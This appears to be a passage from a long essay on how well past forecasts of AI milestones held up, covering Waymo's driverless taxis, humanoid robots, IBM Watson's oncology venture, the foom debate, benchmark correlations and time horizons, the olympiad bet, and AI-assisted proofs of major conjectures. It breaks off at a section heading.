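Waymo is now far ahead of its American rivals. Amazon's Zoox serves small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla's taxis in Austin still had a person on board or following in another car in mid-2026, according to Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Waymo's own position in late 2026 was as follows:

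- **Cities.** It served 15 US cities in October, up from five at the start of the year, and listed 15 more as next, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.
- **Vehicles.** It had 4,488 in November, as reported by Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, passes on Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in some newer cities.
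- **Rides.** It gave 15 million in 2025. In September 2026 it gave 1.53 million in California alone, 50% more than a year earlier, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.
- **Money.** The division of Alphabet that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, though it also includes other businesses.

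Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (about 185 instead of about 1,025), and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently checked 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes, nearly the same as Waymo's figure. There were 68% fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The gap was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did 4% worse. *Rise of the machines*, the underlying study, also finds that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

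Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles of average driving would involve only about three.

A car can be safe without being dependable, because it can avoid many crashes by stopping when it is unsure. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in California in the third quarter. That is about four stops for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. In January, Brooks had written that companies kept this rate secret and that people believed cars needed help every few miles. The rate based on the regulator's figure is much lower, though that figure may leave out advice that a car receives while moving.

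Averages like these also don't show when failures happen together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars blocked busy junctions. The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that failures are independent, but these had a common cause.

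Freeways have been harder than city streets. Waymo stopped using them in May 2026 after several incidents. In June it recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because the software failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The cars began returning to freeways at the end of July. In November Waymo recalled its entire fleet after cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and it had no final fix ready (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). The cars left the freeways again. On the same day as the fleet-wide recall, Waymo issued another because cars did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to.

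In freeway driving, the tolerated error rate seems to have mattered more than the variety of situations. In 2023, Educating Silicon reasoned that freeways should be the easier problem because less varied things happen there. An ordinary freeway trip is indeed less varied, but mistakes at high speed are worse, and a car that is unsure can't simply stop.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as they spread to new cities, much as the Second Thoughts essay would predict. That essay used driving as its main example of a goal that keeps receding, and judged in 2023 that the cars were not ready for general use. Three years later, however, Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a day in California. New difficulties kept appearing, but the company solved or contained enough of them to run a large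 service. The first public driverless service came about 13 years after the Urban Challenge, and reaching 15 cities took another six.

### Robot hands and humanoids

In a 1965 book, Herbert Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. When the deadline passed in 1985, factory robots mostly repeated fixed movements. A 1960 essay that Simon reprinted in the book was a better guide to the future. In it, he wrote that people kept their greatest advantage over machines in the flexible use of their brains, senses and hands, and in using their legs to go wherever they were needed, even over rough ground.

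Robot hands changed very little over the following decades. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today*, Brooks compared a gripper he programmed at Stanford in 1977 with one his company was selling in 2017. Both had two parallel fingers that a screw moved together and apart. By then, warehouse robots could bring whole shelves to a packing station, but a person still had to pick out the right item and put it in a box, despite a huge financial incentive to automate this.

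The best-known demonstration of a more human hand came from OpenAI in October 2019, when its five-fingered robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn, and a neural network controlled the hand. The network was trained in simulation, where OpenAI varied friction, sizes and other conditions so that the skill would carry over to the real world. A full solution from a hard scramble took 43 successful movements, and the hand completed it in two of ten attempts. If the movements were equally difficult, a 20% success rate over all 43 means that each succeeded about 96% of the time, since 0.96⁴³ is roughly 0.2. This was a remarkable research result, but a hand that drops things this often would be useless in a kitchen.

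OpenAI then closed its robotics team, which it confirmed in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said the company could make much faster progress in areas with plenty of data. OpenAI has since returned to robotics, but forecasts based on its 2019 robotic hand would have wrongly assumed that the work would continue without interruption, as did forecasts of a crewed Mars landing based on Apollo.

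Since about 2023, the main approach has been the robot foundation model, a single network trained on pictures, text and recordings from many robots. It turns a camera view and an instruction into movements. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed one such model, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. In the company's tests, performance in new homes rose with the number of training homes, until it was close to that of a model also trained in the test homes. The company acknowledged that the robot did not always succeed on the first attempt. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an earlier model from the company in their own laboratory and reported success on roughly 20–50% of simple tasks.

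Factories are easier because the work repeats. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure said that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its target was to place over 99% correctly, but even 99% would have meant about 900 misplaced parts. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, with remote operators to guide it through chores it had not learned.

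Brooks has built humanoid robots since 1992 and thinks the claims for the current ones are implausible. He notes that companies publish videos of robots working alone, but that people remotely control the object-handling robots he sees in person. He also complains of batteries that last minutes, robots that need help to get up after a fall, and walking robots that are unsafe to stand near. Makers have responded with lighter robots, which are too weak to support an elderly person. Some company leaders partly agree. At an industry event in late 2025, several founders tried to lower expectations, and one compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

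One chief executive has claimed that the company's robots will be in 10% of US households, or about 13 million homes, by 2030. Reaching that number from 10,000 robots would take about 22 years at 38% growth a year, the rate at which total launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket have grown since 2018. It would take six or seven years if the number of robots tripled every year, as Waymo's rides did in 2025. Meeting the 2030 date would therefore require faster growth than Waymo's, and the robots can't yet do the job.

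Robots now weld and paint cars, carry shelves and boxes around warehouses, pick many kinds of goods out of bins, and vacuum floors. A few humanoids load parts or move containers at fixed stations. None of these robots can do general housework in an unfamiliar home without frequent failures or human help.

### Watson's move from quiz show to cancer clinic

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat the quiz show *Jeopardy!*'s two most successful champions, and IBM presented medicine as the next step. This seemed reasonable, since doctors also have to search a huge amount of text and weigh possible answers.

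The cancer hospital MD Anderson in Texas started working with IBM in 2012 on a system to advise its doctors. The hospital had spent about $62 million by the time it shelved the project in 2016, according to a University of Texas audit. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, trained a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in several countries. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations. The documents also showed that the training had relied on a small number of invented patients instead of real records. IBM agreed in 2022 to sell most of its health-data business.

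The quiz had given Watson several things that the clinic did not:

- Every clue had one known answer, and there were many thousands of old clues to practise on. Nobody knows for certain which treatment would have been best for a patient, who can receive only one course of treatment at a time.
- Watson could stay silent when it was unsure. An adviser has to deal with every patient, including the unusual ones for whom doctors most want advice.
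- Mistakes mattered little. In the first of the match's two games, Watson answered Toronto to the final clue, which was about US cities, and still won the match easily.
- The facts mostly stayed the same, whereas cancer treatment changes every year and differs between countries.

Even the evaluations of Watson for Oncology were hard to interpret, because there was no correct answer to check its advice against. It agreed with doctors on 93% of breast cancer cases at a hospital in India, but on only 49% of colon cancer cases at one in South Korea. These figures measure how closely its advice matched local practice, not whether patients would live longer.

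Watson's failure was poor evidence that AI would fail in medicine generally. IBM sold a product before it had the data or the method for the job, and later language models answer medical questions far better. The error was to treat Watson's quiz win as evidence about medicine, which also involves questions in ordinary language but lacks the features that made the win possible.

### How Rodney Brooks's dated predictions have scored

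On 1 January 2018, when expectations for robots and driverless cars were high, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most give a year before which something will not happen. In his January 2026 review, Brooks concluded that they had held up well but were overall a little too optimistic. By his update that summer, 19 were still open. Those most relevant here are:

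| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very close to this by 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 15 cities in October |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
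| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None, by his account |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | None |
| Robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | Not before 2028 | None in service |

Brooks's clearest miss is the driverless taxi, which arrived about eight years before his earliest date. He points out that Waymo relies on remote helpers and does not always stop where the passenger wants. Both differ from what companies had promised, but for most passengers the service is a driverless taxi. He also underestimated how fast it would spread. In the summer of 2026, he expected Waymo to end the year in ten cities and argued that it could not then grow fivefold, to 50, in 2027. From 15 cities, it would have to grow a little over threefold, so his prediction about 50 cities will probably hold, but by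 a smaller margin than he thought.

He also counts large language models as the "next big thing" beyond deep learning that he had expected between 2023 and 2027, although he admits he had no idea what it would be. This is generous, since language models are a form of deep learning. Outside the scorecard, he wrote in a 2018 essay that he was "supremely confident" that no AI program would meet the degree requirements of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for more than fifty years. Models that can prove long-standing conjectures would already manage most of the written work.

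The form of the predictions favours a pessimist. "Not before 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or never, so his prediction about a robot carer counts as fully correct even though he now thinks one is much further off than that. He deserves credit for making his predictions publicly when others were promising the opposite, and he has been right about robots that handle objects for eight years. He has been wrong where a company spent many years and billions of dollars on one physical task, and where the work was done entirely on a computer.

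### A lasting exception, or a shortage of data

Robots may have progressed slowly because physical work is a lasting exception to the rapid progress of AI, as Moravec's paradox suggests. Or they may only lack the data that language models had, in which case they will also progress rapidly once somebody collects it.

Brooks leans towards the first. He predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will still be "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, and says that developers are collecting the wrong data. They rely heavily on video, which does not record touch, a sense people use constantly, for instance to find keys in a pocket. If he is right, more video will not help much, and progress will have to wait for better sensors and hands, which improve more slowly than software.

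The case for the second begins with the size of the gap. In 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Physical Intelligence trained its first model on about 10,000 hours of robot recordings, or a little over one year. A fleet of 10,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 73 million hours a year and match Goldberg's figure in about 12 years. The comparison is rough, because an hour of robot video is not equivalent to an hour of reading, but it suggests that money could reduce the shortage.

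Nobody will buy 10,000 robots that can't do useful work, and without them the data comes slowly. Carmakers avoided this problem because a car with a human driver is useful and can record everything. Remote operators could do the same for robots, since every chore they perform is also a training example. Brooks treats them as proof that humanoids don't work, which is fair only as a judgement of today's products. Surgery may be further along than housework. According to Educating Silicon, surgeons carry out about two million operations a year with the da Vinci robot, which they control by hand, and operations of one type may be similar enough for a system to learn from fairly few recordings.

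Driving is the best evidence that physical tasks are not a lasting exception to AI progress, because it depends on perception and data and effort made it work. But it is also one of the easier physical tasks. A car has three main controls and has to avoid contact, while a humanoid has around 80 joints and constantly has to touch things, which is what simulators reproduce worst. Driving therefore supports the view that household robots will come, but gives little reason to expect them soon. If π0.5 in 2025 was as early a step for housework as the Urban Challenge was for driving, the same intervals would put the first service open to the public in about 2038 and a service in many cities in about 2044. Better learning methods could shorten this, and the greater difficulty of handling objects could lengthen it. The best measure of progress is how many times per hour a robot needs human help in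 homes it has never seen, but few companies publish this.

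## General models: when one success predicts others

AlphaGo and Waymo's cars each do one kind of work, so a forecaster can only judge by analogy what their success means for other problems. A general model is one trained system that performs many kinds of task, so anyone with access can test it on other problems directly. In 2017 people still disagreed about whether simple methods could produce such a system, and they brought AlphaGo Zero into the debate.

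### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether one AI system could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky called "foom". Yudkowsky thought that a better basic design could bring huge gains, and he saw the difference between chimpanzees and humans as an example. Hanson expected progress to depend more on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies.

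Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that DeepMind's new program was evidence for his side of the debate. It had one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two, and it played better without using centuries of human knowledge about Go. DeepMind had also pulled far ahead without relying on a market of specialised suppliers. Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far above human level in about two years. Yudkowsky had expected such speed mainly from systems that improve themselves, so he wrote that reality had turned out more extreme than his position. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI.

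Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could gain on the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. But most software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and programmers struggle mainly with that complexity. He therefore thought AlphaGo Zero, which relied on one tool, was little evidence about systems that must do many things. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, averaged over all domains.

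Hanson was right that a program for one game could not settle the matter. One reader who leaned towards his view said that a long series of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complex would count against it, and language models soon came close to being such a series.

### What language models added to the dispute

Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, commented about three years later that much of Yudkowsky's post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had taken a standard network design, trained it with a lot of computation and beaten many specialised programs. A year later it got much better results, mainly by making the model bigger.

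Yudkowsky has been closer than Hanson on how simple AI systems would be. One network can now translate, write programs and solve olympiad problems without a separate component for each. Companies surround their models with search tools, code interpreters and other software, so some of the complexity Hanson expected remains, but most of the ability comes from the network.

The part of Yudkowsky's argument about human knowledge has held up less well, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Another reader of the 2017 post had expected this, pointing out that a player can work out good Go moves from the board, but people have to read or hear about China to learn facts about it.

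No company has stayed far ahead, either. Kokotajlo judged in 2021 that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else. By late 2025 the ten best models were only about four months of normal progress apart, on a scale devised in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This fits Hanson's picture of competing companies, although he expected them to make different things, and the leading laboratories all make much the same thing.

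Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks far too long. But general models have improved steadily enough for people to measure and extrapolate their progress, which would have been much harder in a foom.

### Scores that rise together

If success in one subject usually comes with success in others, a milestone in mathematics is also evidence of ability in programming. Epoch AI tested this by comparing how models rank on more than a dozen benchmarks. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

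If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that a model that beats another at coding also beats it at mathematics about 75% of the time. For two coding tests, the figure is about 80%. So success in one subject predicts success in another almost as well as it predicts success in the same subject.

Part of the correlation between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats GPT-2 at almost anything, and would do so even if separate teams had worked on each ability. Scores may correlate less among models released within a few months of each other. Epoch AI also warns that each correlation is based on few models, which testers did not choose at random.

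Ho and colleagues went further and summarised each model's ability with a single number. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* sets how steeply scores rise. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

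A milestone on a single test can easily look more sudden than the progress behind it. The fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.2 and a slope of 5, the four models would score about 5%, 10%, 60% and 90%. The jump from 10% to 60% would look like a breakthrough to anyone who watched only this benchmark, although capability rose by only about half a unit.

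The single number works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variation, though the team had fitted it to the same scores. They ran a stricter test with time horizons, a separate measure of how long a task a model can complete. They fitted the relation between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. Individual benchmarks, when used the same way, accounted for a median of 62%.

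The formula does not use release dates, yet the capability of the best models rose almost in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The pace changed once, in April 2024, from about 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models. Those models probably explain why extrapolating the line in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

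The exceptions show where a forecast from one subject to another is weakest. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one involving pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component behind benchmark scores and a much smaller second one that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second component separates models that are good at acting on a computer from those that are good at vision and mathematics. Other researchers disagree about the number of components. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions two 2023 studies, one that found a single general factor and one that found three.

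The method is also unreliable for the hardest new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, forecasters can see that a test is hard but not how hard, so they can't tell from the scores whether success is one year away or ten. Ho and colleagues think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

### Time horizons in different domains

Time horizons can be used to compare kinds of work that have no common score. The research organisation METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. In METR's formula, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is σ(*β* · log₂(*h*/*t*)), where *h* is the horizon and *β* is typically about 0.6. At that value, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would succeed on about 35% of 200-minute tasks and 14% of 800-minute ones.

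METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method from software to other fields by reusing published results from nine benchmarks. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed its usual value of *β* and found the horizon that would produce that score. These estimates are rough, and some of the task lengths are guesses.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
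|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | Roughly 50–200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

A gap of 40 to 100 times is five to seven doublings. With a doubling every four months, computer use was about two years behind software. At self-driving's rate, the same gap would take nine to eleven years to close. A milestone in software was therefore a useful sign of what was coming in computer use, which was improving at a similar rate, but a poor guide to the timing of physical tasks.

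METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing. But it cautions that people tend to publish benchmarks in areas where they expect progress, and that it had data on few fields where models were still weak. It had none on the main skills of managers or nurses. Length is also a bad measure of difficulty for some work. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, since a longer video does not necessarily require more steps of reasoning.

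Even within software, abilities are uneven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR has also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

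### The bet on the mathematics olympiad

Mathematics is the best test of forecasts about general models, because people made predictions in advance and anyone can inspect the results. In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for an event they disagreed about and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

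Christiano calculated that a gold medal was 16/8, or twice, as likely on Yudkowsky's view, so someone who had trusted them equally should afterwards trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour. He added that a smaller change would be reasonable, since neither of them had studied the question closely. One reader thought most people working in deep learning would have put the chance even higher than Yudkowsky did.

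Christiano also foresaw that a program might win gold through luck. Contestants attempt six problems over two days, and four or five full solutions usually earn gold, but in some years most of the problems suit a computer. He also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions below 4%, but he thought this measure was noisy too, because it is difficult to define which problem is hardest.

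In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Readers argued about whether this met the exact terms of the bet, but in substance Yudkowsky, who had given the higher probability, had won. Neither model solved the hardest problem, as Christiano had expected.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal said little about new abilities. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 50 means "brutal":

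| Problem | Subject | Rating | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Replaced a simple insight with long algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through the calculation |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Took the same obvious route as people |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Took the same obvious route as people |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Took the same obvious route as people |
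| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Failed to find the right answer |

The contest normally has two hard problems, but this one had only one, and it was exceptionally hard. Google had already announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The five solved problems were therefore no harder than problems AI had solved before, and the sixth was so hard that AI would have solved it only if progress had been very fast.

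Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. The models could submit only one answer per problem, and they wrote five proofs in ordinary language with no logical gaps. Computers could not check such proofs automatically at the time, so the result suggested that training could make models reliable even on work that is hard to check.

This reading of the problems is convincing, but the result was still a surprise. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a really creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6, normally the hardest of each day. The models solved problem 3, but it turned out to be unusually easy, which explains much of the forecast's error. Even so, the same forecast gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve at least three problems, and two models solved five.

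### From the medal to the Riemann hypothesis

Over the next sixteen months, AI went from contest problems to some of the most famous questions in mathematics. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose hardest problems are at research level, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts. Also in September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid motion, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October, OpenAI released more than 370 further results at once.

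The hardest target was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on a single line, and it has deep consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member had asked Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but improved a bound on how many of the zeros lie on the line. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier.

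On 20 November, about three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the argument.

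In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked, the evening before the release, whether a proof of the hypothesis was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. Mathematicians had previously known only that every non-trivial zero lies less than 1/2 from the critical line. AI had already proved that the distance is at most 3/8, and this partial result turned out to be a better guide than the earlier failure.

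The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP came three days later. This conjecture from the late 1970s concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. A computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* grid with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of *n*. Under the conjecture, no such method exists for the permanent, which has almost the same formula. Aaronson gives Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations for the permanent as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) and OpenAI's as exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". Both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power *n*ᵏ, because *n*ᵏ equals exp(*k* log *n*).

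These results make the medal look more important than Epoch AI thought, but they don't refute its argument. After solving five fairly easy problems, the models could still have improved much more slowly than they did. The speed of improvement up to the medal gave forecasters more reason to expect rapid progress than the medal alone. Language models did badly on the US olympiad when it was held in March 2025. By May, one could solve a medium-hard problem from it, and by July, two could earn gold at the international contest.

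Extrapolating numerical trends would still have underestimated progress. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If that doubled every four months, it would reach about 37 hours, roughly a working week, by the end of 2026. Nobody would have expected an expert to resolve the Riemann hypothesis in a week.

One reason for the gap is that a time horizon describes tasks that a model completes half the time, while a mathematician needs only one correct proof. On METR's curve, a model would complete a task 100 times as long as its horizon in about 2% of attempts, and a checker could discard the rest. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the data, and METR warns that its measurements are already unreliable above 16 hours. A prover can also save the steps that pass, as Lean allows, and work on the others. If every step had to succeed the first time, the chance of completing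 a long proof would be close to zero.

Human guidance also mattered. According to a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do together with an expert, so the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

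Before the 2025 olympiad, Epoch AI wrote that AI systems lacked creativity and that evidence of it would be the most interesting outcome. One of the October results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the solutions to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, complains that the paper containing the proof is horribly written but calls its central construction completely new. Anyone who had treated the lack of creativity as a lasting barrier would have been badly wrong.

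The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres quotes from Kakaes's article, thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Claude apparently succeeded by using more human knowledge than any one mathematician could, whereas AlphaGo Zero improved by discarding human knowledge of Go.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The correlations between benchmarks suggest that models this good at mathematics will also be much better at other things than their predecessors. They are weaker evidence about work that is hard to check, because nearly all benchmarks consist of tasks that someone can score. A forecaster could reasonably expect large gains in software and theoretical physics, and smaller or slower ones in management.

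### A rapid rise and a slower search

Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose even faster than the mathematics scores, from under 1% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in eight months. On the imaginary benchmark with a slope of 5, the same rise would take about two years at the average pace Ho and colleagues measured. General progress may have sped up, the laboratories may have trained for this kind of puzzle, or the puzzles may be so similar in difficulty that once a model can solve some, it can soon solve most. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

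Astra's 100% came from a test setup that suited OpenAI's models. Changing the software around the same model made a difference of almost 30 points, equal to more than a year of progress on some benchmarks. Anyone who uses such a milestone in a forecast needs to know which setup the target problem will allow. A company can adapt its software to a task it cares about, but it can't do this in advance for an unfamiliar task.

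Progress in mathematics was slower in the search for high-rank elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of points that satisfy an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to construct all the solutions in fractions, apart from a finite number. Mathematicians do not know whether ranks can be arbitrarily high, so they look for curves with record-high ranks.

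Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the next record, 29, came 18 years later. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used Claude, with a fairly simple prompt, to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31 within a few days.

The next advance was smaller. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by mid-November people had searched about 10¹⁹ curves, largely with AI, and had found three of rank at least 32. All the record curves came from the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, although one of the searchers, Samuel Li, found several new surfaces on which to use it. After the August records, the mathematician Lewis Combes half-expected a new record every week, meant to show off some unpublished method of reaching arbitrarily high ranks. That did not happen, and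 neither people nor computers seem to have such a method.

High-rank curves are so rare that a large increase in computing power may raise the highest known rank by only one, even though the problem seems ideal for AI because a computer can search for these curves very quickly. Deciding whether ranks have a limit probably takes a new idea, and more searching may not produce one. Quanta published its account on 19 November, under a headline about AI's current limits, and Alpöge released the Riemann proof the next day.

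## How forecasts of AI milestones have scored

A forecaster can look wise or foolish by luck in a single case such as the olympiad bet, so judging forecasters fairly requires many predictions, made in advance and checked afterwards. One large collection, from May and June 2016, also shows what AI researchers expected about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

### What researchers expected in 2016

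For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. The team asked when each of 32 milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. At least 24 respondents considered each milestone. Some gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while others gave the chance of success within fixed periods. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches a 50% chance.

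| Milestone | Median forecast, from mid-2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 3 years (2019) | General models were still behind ordinary people in 2025 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 years (early 2020) | A program called Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 years (early 2022) | Demonstrations, but no dependable robot |
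| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 6 years (2022) | AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019, but no program has dominated the best players |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 6.6 years (early 2023) | Not reached by early 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 years (early 2025) | DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on the 57 standard games in 2020 |
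| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 33.8 years (2050) | Within AI's reach by 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals | 43.4 years (about 2060) | AI proved famous conjectures in 2026, though people had posed them |

The largest errors were in mathematics, where the forecasts were decades too late. Some forecasts that seem too early are hard to judge because the researchers were predicting when a milestone would become feasible, which can happen before anyone achieves it. DeepMind stopped working on StarCraft, and no well-funded lab seems to have made a serious attempt at Angry Birds. Perhaps such a lab could have succeeded within a year, in which case the researchers were right about feasibility.

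### Scoring the survey

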